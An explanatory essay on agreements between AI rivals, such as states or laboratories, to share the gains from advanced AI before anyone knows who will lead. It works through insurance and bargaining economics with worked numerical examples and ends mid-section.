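# Agreeing to share the gains from AI before anyone knows who will lead

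## What an early sharing deal is

An early sharing deal is an agreement on how to divide the gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), made while the parties are still unsure who will lead. The parties may be two states, or two of the companies, known in the field as laboratories, that develop the most capable AI systems. Each might get far enough ahead to collect very large gains, but knows that its rival might do so instead. Under the deal, the winner gives part of its gains to the other party. Why would either party promise to share gains it might have kept, and would the winner keep that promise?

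Early sharing deals are usually compared to insurance, as in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do; Forethought is a research organisation.) Householders can agree to pool money against fire, but only while nobody knows whose house will burn down. Two AI rivals would likewise insure each other, without an outside insurer. The comparison fails on enforcement, because a court can compel a householder to contribute, whereas the party that owes under an early sharing deal has just become the strongest party there is. A reader who commented on the paper's summary, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, thought it dangerous to assume that the winner would honour such a deal, since stronger parties have so often broken earlier ones.

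### The prize and the three moments of a deal

The prize means the gains, such as profit, resources or power, that go to whoever leads when AI becomes decisive. A given party's probability of winning the prize without a deal is *p*. An ordinary lead might be better models, more chips or a head start of some months, and rivals can tolerate one for years. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take most of the prize whatever the others do. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes one way it might arise. The first party to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities, might gain so much from being first that it could determine the whole future by itself. The paper presents this as a salient possibility but does not claim that it is likely.

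Forethought gives a numerical example of such a contest. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. With a deal, each will get 5,000. The example is simpler than any real contest because it assumes that one side will certainly win outright unless they agree to share, that both sides know this, and that they agree on the odds.

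An early sharing deal passes through three stages. The first is *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will lead. In the example, *p* is 0.5, so both sides face the same gamble and can want the same contract. In the second stage, evidence begins to favor one side, and its *p* rises to 0.8 or 0.95. That side now worries less about losing and is more reluctant to promise 5,000 units to its rival. The third stage is *ex post*, after the outcome is known. One side holds 10,000 units, owes half of them, and no longer needs the insurance it received in return. Anyone who first proposes sharing at this point is asking for a gift. The rivals therefore have to sign in the first stage, and the agreement has to hold through the other two.

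The period before anyone knows who will lead in AI resembles what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, a condition in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both used the idea to ask what a fair society would look like. The veil over AI is only partial, because a government knows roughly how many chips and engineers it has, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that some places are less likely than others to develop advanced AI first.

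### Why a sure share can beat a gamble

Economists analyse choices of this kind with expected utility. They give each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the party values it. They then multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add up the results. A party is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. This happens when each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the unit before it.

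An appendix to the Forethought paper has a small example that amounts to a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, A holds 100 units and B holds 25; if it lands tails, they hold the reverse. Both have a utility equal to the square root of what they hold, so 100 units give a utility of 10 and 25 units give 5. The expected utility of the gamble, for either of them, is

½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5.

Now suppose they agree beforehand to pool everything and split it equally. The total is 125 units however the coin lands, so each gets 62.5 units for certain, and the square root of 62.5 is about 7.91. Both are better off, although the deal creates no new resources.

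The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a party values as much as its gamble. Here it is 56.25 units, the number whose square root is 7.5. (The paper does not print this figure or the next one, but both follow from its numbers.) Each party would take any larger guaranteed sum over the coin toss. The two parties' certainty equivalents total 112.5 of the 125 units. The remaining 12.5 units are the surplus, or the gain available from a deal.

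The result holds for any party whose utility curve flattens as its resources grow, not just for the square root, because Jensen's inequality implies that such a party will prefer the average of a gamble to the gamble itself. The two parties' fortunes need not be exact opposites, as long as they do not rise and fall in perfect step. The case for sharing also doesn't require AI to give one party a decisive strategic advantage, since the unlucky party in the coin toss still holds 25 units. But the case is much stronger when the gap between winning and losing is larger. If the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, and the parties care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, Forethought calculates a certainty equivalent of only 100 units each, a fiftieth of what an equal split would guarantee.

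The case for pooling depends on states and laboratories being risk averse, which is open to question. Bostrom and colleagues think that most actors value additional wealth less the more they have, and find it plausible that individuals value power the same way. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10 percent chance of power over ten people and a 90 percent chance of power over none. But the leaders of a state or laboratory in a race for AI may not be like most people. A ruler who valued every additional unit of resources equally would be indifferent between the coin toss and a sure 62.5 units, and would gain nothing from pooling. Such a ruler might still strike a bargain with a more cautious rival by taking on more of the risk in exchange for a larger average share.

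### What the parties could share

So far the prize has been a number of units. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sort the things that a leader could actually hand over by their place in the production of AI:

- Development resources are what goes into building an AI system. The chief one is compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which states could pool or subsidise through cloud services. Skilled engineers, data and knowledge of training methods also belong here.
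- Access to finished systems can take the form of ordinary applications, an interface through which other software can call on a model, or publication of the model itself for anyone to download.
- Financial proceeds can come from companies, for instance under the proposed Windfall Clause, by which developers would pledge a share of any profits above a very high threshold. They can also come from public bodies, which could tax AI profits to pay for foreign aid, set up a multilateral fund, or buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad.

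The report focuses mainly on poorer countries, few of which have any chance of winning the AI race. But one motive it lists applies to rivals: a state that expects a share even if it loses has less to fear from losing, and so less reason to race recklessly.

What to share matters more between rivals than in development aid. Rivals can transfer money after the contest is over, so it need not affect who wins. Sharing compute and training methods strengthens the recipient during the contest, and Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology could draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Cloud access doesn't give the loser secure insurance, because the winner can withdraw it at any time. The report counts this control as an advantage of cloud computing, but it is a weakness for a loser who depends on the winner's servers.

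Forethought adds claims on resources that nobody yet owns, such as a fraction of the Sun's energy or title to other stars. These could make up most of the gains from AI if it brings very rapid growth, and promising a share of them costs nothing today. How easily private parties could trade such claims depends on how governments hand them out. If governments hold auctions, the parties to a deal can leave present wealth with a third party for the recipient to bid with later. The radio spectrum is a precedent. People treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million and later ones raised tens of billions. If governments instead give every citizen an equal certificate, present wealth may be trivial compared with the windfall, and any sizeable deal has to commit future income. If the law bans the sale of these resources, the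 parties can trade only political influence over their use.

### States and laboratories

A deal between states is harder to enforce than a deal on the same terms between laboratories, because no authority above the United States and China can enforce a contract between them. States do keep many agreements out of concern for their reputation or fear of sanctions, but neither is likely to deter a government that could win a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word. Forethought's paper discusses substitutes for enforcement, including having both sides grow at the same pace so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the deal safely, and jointly building a force controlled by AI systems designed to uphold the terms. The paper's conclusion about whether any of this would work is fairly uncertain, though more hopeful than not.

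Two laboratories in the same country can go to court, but the law itself can limit what they promise to share. In most common-law jurisdictions, according to Forethought, a party generally cannot sign away income it expects from a contract that does not exist yet, and much of the income from advanced AI would come from such contracts. Dennis and colleagues note that directors' duties to shareholders may also limit how much profit a company can give to outsiders. A pledge made before the profits exist is easier to defend, since it costs little at the time and improves the company's public image. Dennis and colleagues think companies are more likely to keep such a pledge if it is legally binding from the start.

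Courts also depend on the state to enforce their rulings. They can protect a losing laboratory against a winner that has become very rich. But if the winner's AI systems made it more powerful than its own government, the loser would be like a losing state, with no court able to enforce the deal.

### Where the idea came from

Bostrom and colleagues made the insurance argument before the current race took shape, in a paper whose first version dates from 2016. They observed that nobody could be sure when or where advanced AI would arrive, or who would build it. Since most actors dislike large risks to their wealth, they reasoned that an insurance-like scheme to redistribute some of the gains would be generally beneficial. They also pointed out that generosity costs little when an economy is enormous. In their illustration, 5 percent of world output would pay every person alive $40,000 a year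 once output had grown to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level. The rest of the world might do almost as well if a super-rich state gave away 0.1 percent as if it gave away 10 percent, so it mainly matters that the state gives something.

A moral version of the idea was circulating at about the same time. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, the shared-benefit principle, holds that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible." Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, asked researchers what they made of it. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, stressed that people were declaring "in advance, before we know who really has it" that AI would not be a private good, even though some company or nation would get it first. An early sharing deal is also made in advance, but it is a bargain, whereas nobody gives anything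 up in exchange for this promise, and the principle names no parties or amounts. In the same article, the philosopher Patrick Lin objected that the principle implicitly assumes consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results, which can justify harming a few to benefit many. A contract between rivals is less open to this objection, because each party consents for its own reasons.

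The engineer Eric Drexler made the argument from scale in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk at a conference in London. He compared an economy that grows by 50 percent with one that grows a thousandfold. In the first, if one of two parties takes 90 percent of the total, the other ends up significantly worse off than it began. In the second, the party left with 10 percent is still far better off than when it started. Drexler drew curves in which utility rises as the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. For example, if two parties start with half each and the economy grows by 50 percent, a party that keeps its half gains about 37 percent of the utility it would gain by taking everything. If the economy grows a thousandfold, it gains about 91 percent. A fair share is then nearly as good as the whole, and a party that tries to take the whole invites a conflict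 that could lose it far more than the remaining 9 percent. Drexler concluded that, allowing for risk, trying to take everything has a negative value.

This is a good argument for moderation, but it has two gaps. The first is that people object to a rival's wealth partly because the rival may use it against them. Drexler acknowledged this, and he needed genuinely defensive military technology to close the gap. The second concerns timing. As long as grabbing everything is dangerous, his argument applies as well to a party already in front as to one that does not know its chances. Grabbing everything is no longer dangerous for a party with a decisive strategic advantage, and 9 percent is still worth having.

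Forethought's March 2026 paper argues that some agreements can be made only while the outcome is uncertain, because their gains come from trading one possible outcome against another. It therefore rejects the common view that humanity should put off momentous agreements until it has had time to reflect and knows more about the world AI will bring. The paper describes three kinds of agreement that depend on uncertainty: deals about who gets the larger share of resources, deals about how large the total will be, and deals whose terms depend on which moral or theoretical view turns out to be right. Early sharing deals between rivals are of the first kind. The paper tentatively rates such deals between major powers as the most promising of all those it considers, and also the hardest to bring about.

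## How insurance makes sharing attractive to both sides

Forethought's figure of 100 guaranteed units for each side holds only at even odds. The same model also gives the value of a deal when one side is ahead, and the range of terms both sides would accept.

### The surplus and the bargaining range

Suppose the United States wins the prize with probability *p* and China wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, which is 4 for the winner's 10,000 units and 0 for the loser's 1 unit. The expected utility of racing is therefore 4*p* for the United States and 4(1 − *p*) for China. Raising 10 to the power of a utility turns it back into resources, so the two certainty equivalents are

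10^(4*p*) for the United States and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) for China.

A deal has 10,000 units to hand out. Forethought subtracts both certainty equivalents and arrives at the surplus:

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

The paper prints the surpluses in the table below, and the certainty equivalents follow from its formulas.

| Chance that the US wins | US certainty equivalent | Chinese certainty equivalent | Surplus |
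|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus shrinks slowly at first as the stronger side's chance of winning rises, because that side's certainty equivalent starts so low. It is 100 units at even odds and grows tenfold with every 25 percentage points of extra probability, so it is still only 1,000 when the United States has a 75 percent chance of winning. Most of the decline in the surplus comes in the last few percentage points.

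Each side will accept any share above its certainty equivalent. If the United States has an even chance of leading, its share could lie anywhere between 1 and 99 percent. If its chance is 90 percent, it needs a share of at least 40 percent, and if its chance is 99 percent, it needs at least 91 percent. Some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but the terms become very lopsided as one side's lead becomes more likely. An even split gives the United States 5,000 units, whose logarithm is about 3.7, so it will accept that split only if 4*p* is no more than 3.7, where *p* is its chance of leading. This means *p* can be at most about 0.92. By the same calculation, China will accept an even split only if *p* is at least about 0.08.

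This range is surprisingly wide. In the model, if the United States had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would hold 9,000 units on average by racing, but it prefers a guaranteed 5,000 because racing carries a 10 percent chance of ending up with 1.

### Choosing a split

In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962), the economist Karl Borch studied a similar problem among insurance companies that pass risks on to one another. He showed that a market can set a price for risk at which supply equals demand. But if every company takes that price as given, the market will not in general reach a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The companies have to negotiate to get there. Two AI rivals would have to negotiate anyway, since there is no market in shares of the gains from AI.

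Borch's work also yields a test of whether a contract wastes any of the possible gains. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) reviews the theory. In an optimal contract, the ratio between the parties' marginal utilities (the value to each of one more unit of resources) is the same in every outcome. If the ratio differed between outcomes, both parties could gain by giving up a little in the outcome where they needed resources less and receiving a little where they needed them more. With logarithmic utility, doubling a party's resources halves its marginal utility, so each side's share of the prize in Forethought's example should be the same whoever wins. For example, a contract passes the test if it gives the United States 70 percent whether it wins or loses.

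A contract that lets the winner keep the larger part fails the test, though the waste can be small. Forethought does not work out the value of such contracts, but it can be calculated from Forethought's numbers. If each side is equally likely to win and the winner keeps 80 percent, the contract is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 4,000 units, compared with 5,000 for an even split. If the winner keeps 99 percent, the contract is still worth 995, almost ten times as much as no deal. So promising the loser even 1 percent gives both sides a large proportional gain, and a winner that owes so little has less reason to break its word.

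*Optimal Risk Exchanges*, a paper on insurance pools, explains that the parties' utility functions determine the form of an efficient contract but leave the size of each share to negotiation. The paper narrows the choice to a single contract by requiring, for fairness, that no company profit at the others' expense over the long run. If the United States had a 90 percent chance of winning and the two powers applied this rule by giving each side its average payoff from racing, the United States would receive about 9,000 units and China about 1,000. An even split would give China five times as much. Both governments would gain from either contract. But insurers exchange risks year after year, so their gains and losses have time to average out, whereas the AI race may happen only once.

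### Other ways of valuing resources

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Other utility functions give the following results for the same prize. The calculations for parties with square-root utility and for risk-neutral parties are not Forethought's.

| How both sides value resources | Certainty equivalent at even odds | Surplus at even odds | Chances of winning at which both accept an even split |
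|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 9,800 | 8% to 92% |
| Square root | 2,550 | about 4,900 | 30% to 70% |
| Every unit equally (risk-neutral) | about 5,000 | none | 50% only |

Square-root utility flattens more gently than logarithmic utility, so the surplus from sharing is half as large. An even split is also much more fragile, because a side with a 75 percent chance of winning would already refuse it. Risk-neutral parties gain nothing from insurance.

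The value of insurance also depends on how much the loser keeps. With logarithmic utility, if the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, each side's certainty equivalent would rise from 100 to 1,000 and the surplus would fall to about 8,000. Insurance is therefore less attractive to a state that expects to survive defeat with its territory and much of its economy intact.

Concern for rank can remove the surplus from a deal. Suppose each side cares only about the logarithm of the ratio of its resources to its rival's. Winning is then worth 4, losing is worth −4, and both an even split and a gamble at even odds are worth 0. At any other odds, a split that raises one side's utility lowers the other's by the same amount, so no deal can benefit both. If each side instead gives its rival's resources half the weight it gives its own, both again have a reason to insure. The even gamble is then worth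 1 and the even split about 1.85.

Drexler hoped that abundance could leave everyone's rank intact, with billionaires still on top and building starships, and the poorest people still at the bottom with only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people whose ranks are already settled, but it cannot satisfy two governments that both insist on coming first. They could still agree to a tie if each feared coming second more than it wanted to come first.

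### A race that could destroy the prize

Besides the danger of losing the race, there is also a danger that developers might lose control of a powerful AI system and ruin both sides. Suppose the race carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves each side with 1 unit, and the United States has a 95 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With logarithmic utility, its certainty equivalent falls from 6,310 to 2,630 units. If a deal would remove the risk of catastrophe, the surplus doubles, from 3,688 to about 7,370 units. Even risk-neutral parties would then gain from a deal. At even odds, each values the race at about 4,500 units instead of 5,000, which leaves a surplus of about 1,000.

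These gains depend on the deal removing the danger. If both sides sign but keep racing as before, the 10 percent risk applies to the shared prize just as it did to the gamble. The smallest share each side will accept is then the same as it was without the catastrophe.

The favourite has the most to lose from the danger of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's. The surplus model does not depend on this stronger claim, because a favourite can prefer a deal to racing even if racing would leave it better off than it is today.

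### More than two parties

Forethought's model has two powers, but its formula can be extended to three, each with a one-in-three chance of winning. Each power's certainty equivalent drops to about 22 units and the surplus rises to about 9,935, because each is now more likely to lose than to win. An equal split would guarantee each power 3,333 units.

Getting all three parties to sign is difficult. If only two agree to share, the value of each one's position rises from 22 units to only about 292, because the third may still win everything. If the third joins, that value rises to 3,333. The third party can therefore demand far more than a third of the prize, and in principle the other two would let it have up to about 9,400 units. Forethought notes the general problem in a discussion of collective deals between individuals, where any one person can threaten to hold out and coordination gets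 harder as the number of people grows.

A party that refuses to sign, however, gets no insurance and keeps a gamble worth only 22 units. It does better if the deal also makes the race safer, because it then benefits from the added safety without sharing its winnings. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several laboratories that compete for commercial leadership under a common risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Each one races harder when there are more of them, provided that the total danger at a given research effort does not depend on their number. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because the others still gain as much as before from speeding up. A partial deal can therefore insure its members quite well but do little to protect them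 from a catastrophe.

### When one party minds risk less

Two parties whose fortunes rise and fall together gain nothing from pooling, but they can still trade risk if one of them minds it less. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if AI makes society very rich and 10 if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely. Annie is risk-neutral, so she values her prospects at their average of 55 units. Bob has logarithmic utility, so he would accept a guaranteed 31.6 units in exchange for his.

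They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units in the rich outcome and that Annie will give Bob 8 in the poor one. Annie then has 130 units in the rich outcome and 2 in the poor one, an average of 66. Bob has 70 or 18, which is worth about as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5. His average falls from 55 to 44, and he accepts that loss in return for a smaller gap between the two outcomes. A farmer who sells wheat before the harvest makes the same kind of trade with a speculator, who takes on the risk of a low price in return for a higher average profit.

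Annie cannot insure Bob completely. They have only 20 units between them in the poor outcome, so she could not guarantee him even the 31.6 that his original gamble was worth. Similarly, insurance against AI producing less wealth than expected can only be paid from the wealth that exists when that happens.

Differences in caution also affect how the two sides would split a fixed prize. Suppose the United States is risk-neutral, China has logarithmic utility, and the odds are even. The United States values its gamble at about 5,000 units and China at 100, which leaves a surplus of about 4,900. (This case is not in the paper, but it combines two of its assumptions.) A deal is still worth making, but China's share can now lie only between 1 and 50 percent, so the bolder side always gets at least half. Each government therefore has a reason to appear less worried about losing than it is, and if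 both exaggerate too much, they may miss a deal that would have suited them.

Two equally cautious parties can make a similar trade if they need resources in different circumstances. Forethought imagines that Clara cares more than David about having resources if they turn out to help relieve wild animals' suffering. David can promise to pay her in that case, in exchange for her promise to pay him otherwise.

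Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates covers any number of parties that make a common decision under uncertainty and share the result. Aase describes one standard case in which each member's share of the group's risk is proportional to its risk tolerance, the inverse of its risk aversion. In a group of two, a member with three times its partner's tolerance would carry three quarters of the risk. The members also make fixed side payments, because otherwise a member who owned little but minded risk less could end up with most of the group's wealth.

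In a contract of this kind, which economists call linear, each member receives a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's main result about linear contracts by showing that they are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate whose members hold different beliefs. Rivals who disagree about the odds are therefore not limited to a simple percentage split.

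### Whether governments and founders fear risk

Forethought assumes that the United States and China are both risk-averse, and Drexler used the logarithm as an illustration. The main objection is that people who lead great powers or found AI laboratories may want control over the future, and may value half of it less than half as much as all of it.

The objection is worth taking seriously partly because power may grow faster than resources. A commenter on Forethought's summary thought it more than 50 percent likely that military power, and with it bargaining power, would outgrow resources in the deep future. If each side's utility rose with the square of its resources, each would demand about 7,070 guaranteed units to give up an even chance of winning all 10,000, so no split could satisfy both. The commenter therefore argued for a joint American and Chinese AI, which would present a united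 front to any alien civilisation humanity met. On that view, the two powers should combine their strength under joint control, because dividing the resources would waste some of it.

The theory of syndicates offers another reason for doubt. When a group shares risk efficiently, its risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances, and Aase infers that a nation is less risk-averse than its citizens. A state can build a railway that would be too risky for any one citizen to finance, because each citizen bears only a tiny part of any loss. But if a rival took almost everything a nation had, each citizen would lose almost everything, however many people shared the loss.

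Officials who race may also seem to love risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. This is a conjecture about future officials, and even if it proves right, it will not show that they are indifferent to risk. In Forethought's model, a government that is sure to lose if it holds back expects 1 unit. If a catastrophe would also leave it with 1 unit, it has nothing to lose by racing, however cautious it is. Such a government gambles because it dreads losing, so it would also value insurance against losing.

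In two formal models, the payoffs alone are enough to produce reckless behaviour, so a reckless race would be weak evidence that the racers like risk. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players rush to deploy AI even when they expect to be worse off on average, because waiting has little value when the winner takes everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading state and a lagging one that must decide whether to pause. The laggard becomes desperate when both states are confident that superintelligence is possible and neither gives enough weight to catastrophe.

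Some measured evidence about company executives supports the insurance argument. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) reports that when the decision analyst Ronald Howard interviewed top executives, he typically found a risk tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of their firm's equity. Risk tolerance here is a sum of money, and an executive will accept a coin toss to win that sum only if the possible loss is no more than about half of it. By this rule, the head of a firm with $6 billion in equity would refuse an even chance of gaining $1 billion or losing $600 million, although the gamble is favourable on average.

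Someone that cautious about a tenth of the firm would probably pay a lot to insure the rest. But Howard's interviews date from the 1980s at the latest and concerned corporate money. Founders who have staked their careers on building AI first may be bolder than the executives he met, and people who are cautious with a company's money may not be as cautious about political power.

Smith also describes a proposal, sometimes called the subscription model, in which a firm would make its attitude to risk explicit by declaring its utility curve, perhaps in its charter. Employees and shareholders would accept the curve by choosing to join. If an AI laboratory did this, its rival would know whether the laboratory wanted insurance and the smallest share of the prize it would accept.

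## How news about who is ahead destroys the insurance

Rivals can insure each other against losing the AI race only while neither knows who will win. But evidence about the race keeps arriving, such as a new model topping the rankings, a chip factory failing, or a spy's report on a rival's laboratory. Such news is valuable to whoever hears it first, but it can leave both sides worse off if it reaches them before they sign an agreement.

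### A forecast worth paying to suppress

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explained why with an imaginary community that has only one good, corn. Each person has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the year is good or 80 if it is bad. The probability of a good year is 60 percent. People can trade promises to deliver corn only if the year is good, or only if it is bad. At the prices that balance supply and demand, a unit promised for a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a unit promised for a bad year costs 0.5 because corn will be scarcer then. Nobody trades at these prices, because everyone is alike.

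Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. Her bad-year corn will never exist, but the others will still pay 0.5 a unit for a promise of it. She sells all 80 units for 40 units of today's corn, buys 133 units of good-year corn with that, and ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200. She can do even better by putting everything she owns into good-year corn and then announcing what she knows, because its price will jump from 0.3 to 0.5.

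Now suppose everyone learns the news at once. Promises of bad-year corn lose all their value, so nobody can sell them, and everyone has 200 units next year, as they would have had anyway. Expected utility is 9.537 with or without the forecast, so the community should pay nothing for it, even though any one member would have paid a great deal to hear it alone.

Public news is useless in this first case, but it does harm when people's fortunes differ, because they then have something to insure. If some farmers prosper in good years and others in bad ones, announcing which kind of year is coming before they have traded enriches one group and leaves the other with nothing to offer in exchange. Nobody knows beforehand which group will gain, so people who dislike risk would rather not hear the news. Hirshleifer called this added danger a "distributive risk" and concluded that the community would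 pay a forecaster to stay silent until trading was over.

Economists now call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. It also appears in Forethought's coin toss. If the two parties learn the result before they agree to pool, the winner has no reason to share. Expecting to learn it early therefore lowers each party's expected utility from 7.91 back to 7.5.

Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, showed that better public information can make every party worse off. This happens when the parties share risks in competitive markets and their combined demand for claims on each outcome equals that of a representative agent, an imaginary person who owns all their wealth. The representative agent is indifferent to the information, so an official who judged an announcement only by its effect on total wealth would see no harm in it.

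The United States and China in Forethought's example nearly meet this condition. Both have logarithmic utility and agree on the odds, so moving wealth from one to the other would not change what they jointly want to buy. A single owner of both countries would not care which one won the 10,000 units. But two governments bargain over terms instead of trading at market prices, so how much news harms them depends on how they bargain.

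### A public test just before signing

Suppose the two governments have even odds and are about to sign when an independent institute announces a public test of their best AI systems. The test will put one side's chance of winning at 90 percent and the other's at 10, and each side is equally likely to come out ahead. By Forethought's formula, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side is ahead. If the test instead puts the odds at 99 to 1, the surplus will fall to 879.

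These figures can mislead, because the prize is still 10,000 units. The 3,784 units missing from the surplus after the milder test are now part of what the leader demands before it will sign. This hurts both sides because, before the test, neither knows whether it will be making those demands or facing them.

The table shows what the prospect of a deal is worth to each government before the test, as a guaranteed number of units. In the third column, shares follow the odds, as they would in a competitive market, so a 90 percent favourite gets 9,000 units and its rival gets 1,000. In the last column, each side gets its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus. (These two columns are not in Forethought's paper, but they use its assumptions.)

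| Favourite's chance after the test | Surplus | Worth to each side if shares follow the odds | Worth to each side if they halve the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no test) | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 3,000 | 4,587 |
| 99% | 879 | 995 | 2,052 |
| 100% | none | 100 | 100 |

A test that reveals the winner for certain destroys the insurance completely and leaves each side with the 100 units that its gamble was worth. A milder test that makes one side a 90 percent favourite does much less damage if the leader bargains gently. It could do none if both governments regarded equal shares as the only fair terms, because a 90 percent favourite still prefers an even split to racing, so both would still sign. A 99 percent favourite would rather race than accept an even split, so the agreement would fail.

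### Why waiting shrinks the surplus

The odds can also move back towards even, and a side that is behind may hope they will. Forethought proves that waiting for news still lowers the surplus on average, whatever the odds are today.

The proof starts from the fact that *p* is a martingale, meaning that its expected value tomorrow equals its value today. If both sides expected the evidence to raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 by next month, they would already have raised it to 0.6. News can still move *p* a long way, but the possible moves up and down average out to zero.

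The surplus does not respond evenly to those moves. Its second derivative with respect to *p* is

−16 × (ln 10)² × (10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*))),

which is negative for every *p*. The curve is therefore concave, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere, and a move away from even odds costs more than an equal move back towards them gains. By Jensen's inequality, the expected surplus after the news can't exceed the surplus today.

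For example, suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, which gives a surplus of 8,409. Next month's news will move that chance to either 70 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The surplus would rise by 944 at 70 percent and fall by 2,392 at 90 percent, so on average it would fall by 724.

Forethought uses logarithmic utility, but the result holds for any two risk-averse parties. A risk-averse party's utility flattens as its resources grow, so its certainty equivalent rises ever more steeply as its chance of winning increases. Subtracting both parties' certainty equivalents from a fixed prize therefore always leaves a concave curve.

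A favourite may still want to wait. If the two sides always halve the surplus, the United States gets 5,789 units by signing now, at 80 percent, but waiting until next month is worth 6,091 to it. China gets 4,211 by signing now, and waiting is worth only 3,759 to it. According to Forethought, the weaker side can compensate the stronger one for not waiting. In this example, which is not from the paper, China could give up between 301 and 452 more units and both governments would prefer to sign now. Their joint gain from not waiting is about 150 units, much less than the 724 by which the surplus shrinks.

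The proof assumes that both sides hold the same beliefs, that they revise them as probability theory requires, and that the prize stays the same whatever they learn. If their beliefs differ, they may pay for the news that ends their insurance. Hirshleifer gave the example of a horse race that costs $100 to stage, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners are each sure that their own horse will bring them $90, they will split the cost. Two laboratories that both expect to top a public ranking might welcome the ranking for the same reason.

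### When only one side knows

Secret news does a different kind of damage. Suppose American officials privately learn that their country's chance of winning is either 99 percent or 1 percent. China still thinks the odds are even and offers an equal split. If the United States is ahead, it will refuse, because it needs at least 9,120 units to give up a 99 percent chance of winning. If it is behind, it will sign. China therefore gets its deal only when it would almost certainly have won without one. For China, making the offer is only as good as having 74 guaranteed units, while making no offer is as good as having 100.

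This problem is adverse selection, the tendency of insurance to attract people who expect to claim on it. A government that proposes equal shares reveals that it is probably not far ahead, so its rival has reason to ask for more. The two can still reach a deal on harsh terms. If China offered 9,200 units, the United States would sign no matter what it had learned. China would keep 800, eight times what its gamble is worth.

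Smaller secrets need not destroy the insurance. A government that secretly has a 90 percent chance of winning may still sign an even split, so signing doesn't reveal its advantage. With square-root utility, however, it would refuse.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) relates the problem to bargaining theory. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately how much they value a good, no procedure can guarantee that they will trade whenever both would gain. James Fearon and others have traced avoidable wars to similar uncertainty about an opponent's capabilities and aims. These failures occur because each side has an incentive to conceal what it knows, so more capable negotiators would not necessarily avoid them.

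Rivals also have a reason to seek out secret news. Hoy and Polborn (1998), in *The Value of Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market*, found that people have an incentive to learn their own risk if insurers cannot see whether they have. The existence of a test then changes the premium for everyone. Depending on the conditions, everyone may gain, everyone may lose, or some may gain while others lose. Banning insurers from asking about the results would not solve the problem. Friedman, in *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off*, criticizes a commencement speaker who wanted to protect people from insurers' use of their genetic information for overlooking adverse selection. He argues that a test for a bad heart could make that risk as uninsurable as the risk of being born poor.

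Rivals could end the secrecy by publishing what they know, but that would expose them to the Hirshleifer effect. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) found a similar tension when language models bargained over the sale of a single good and every completed trade created the same total gain. When GPT-5.1 had four messages to negotiate, full disclosure raised its agreement rate from 70 to 93.3 percent, but among the deals it reached, a score for how evenly the parties divided the gains fell from 0.84 to 0.24. The effect varied between models, and some reached more balanced terms when they had longer to talk. A sale between language models is only loose evidence about governments, which will often have even longer to negotiate.

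### What disclosure is good for

If news only changed the odds, both sides would be wise to avoid it until they had signed. Hirshleifer acknowledged that this changes when people can act on what they learn, for example by investing in whatever will pay off in the coming year. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call the gain from better decisions the Blackwell effect and contrast it with the Hirshleifer effect.

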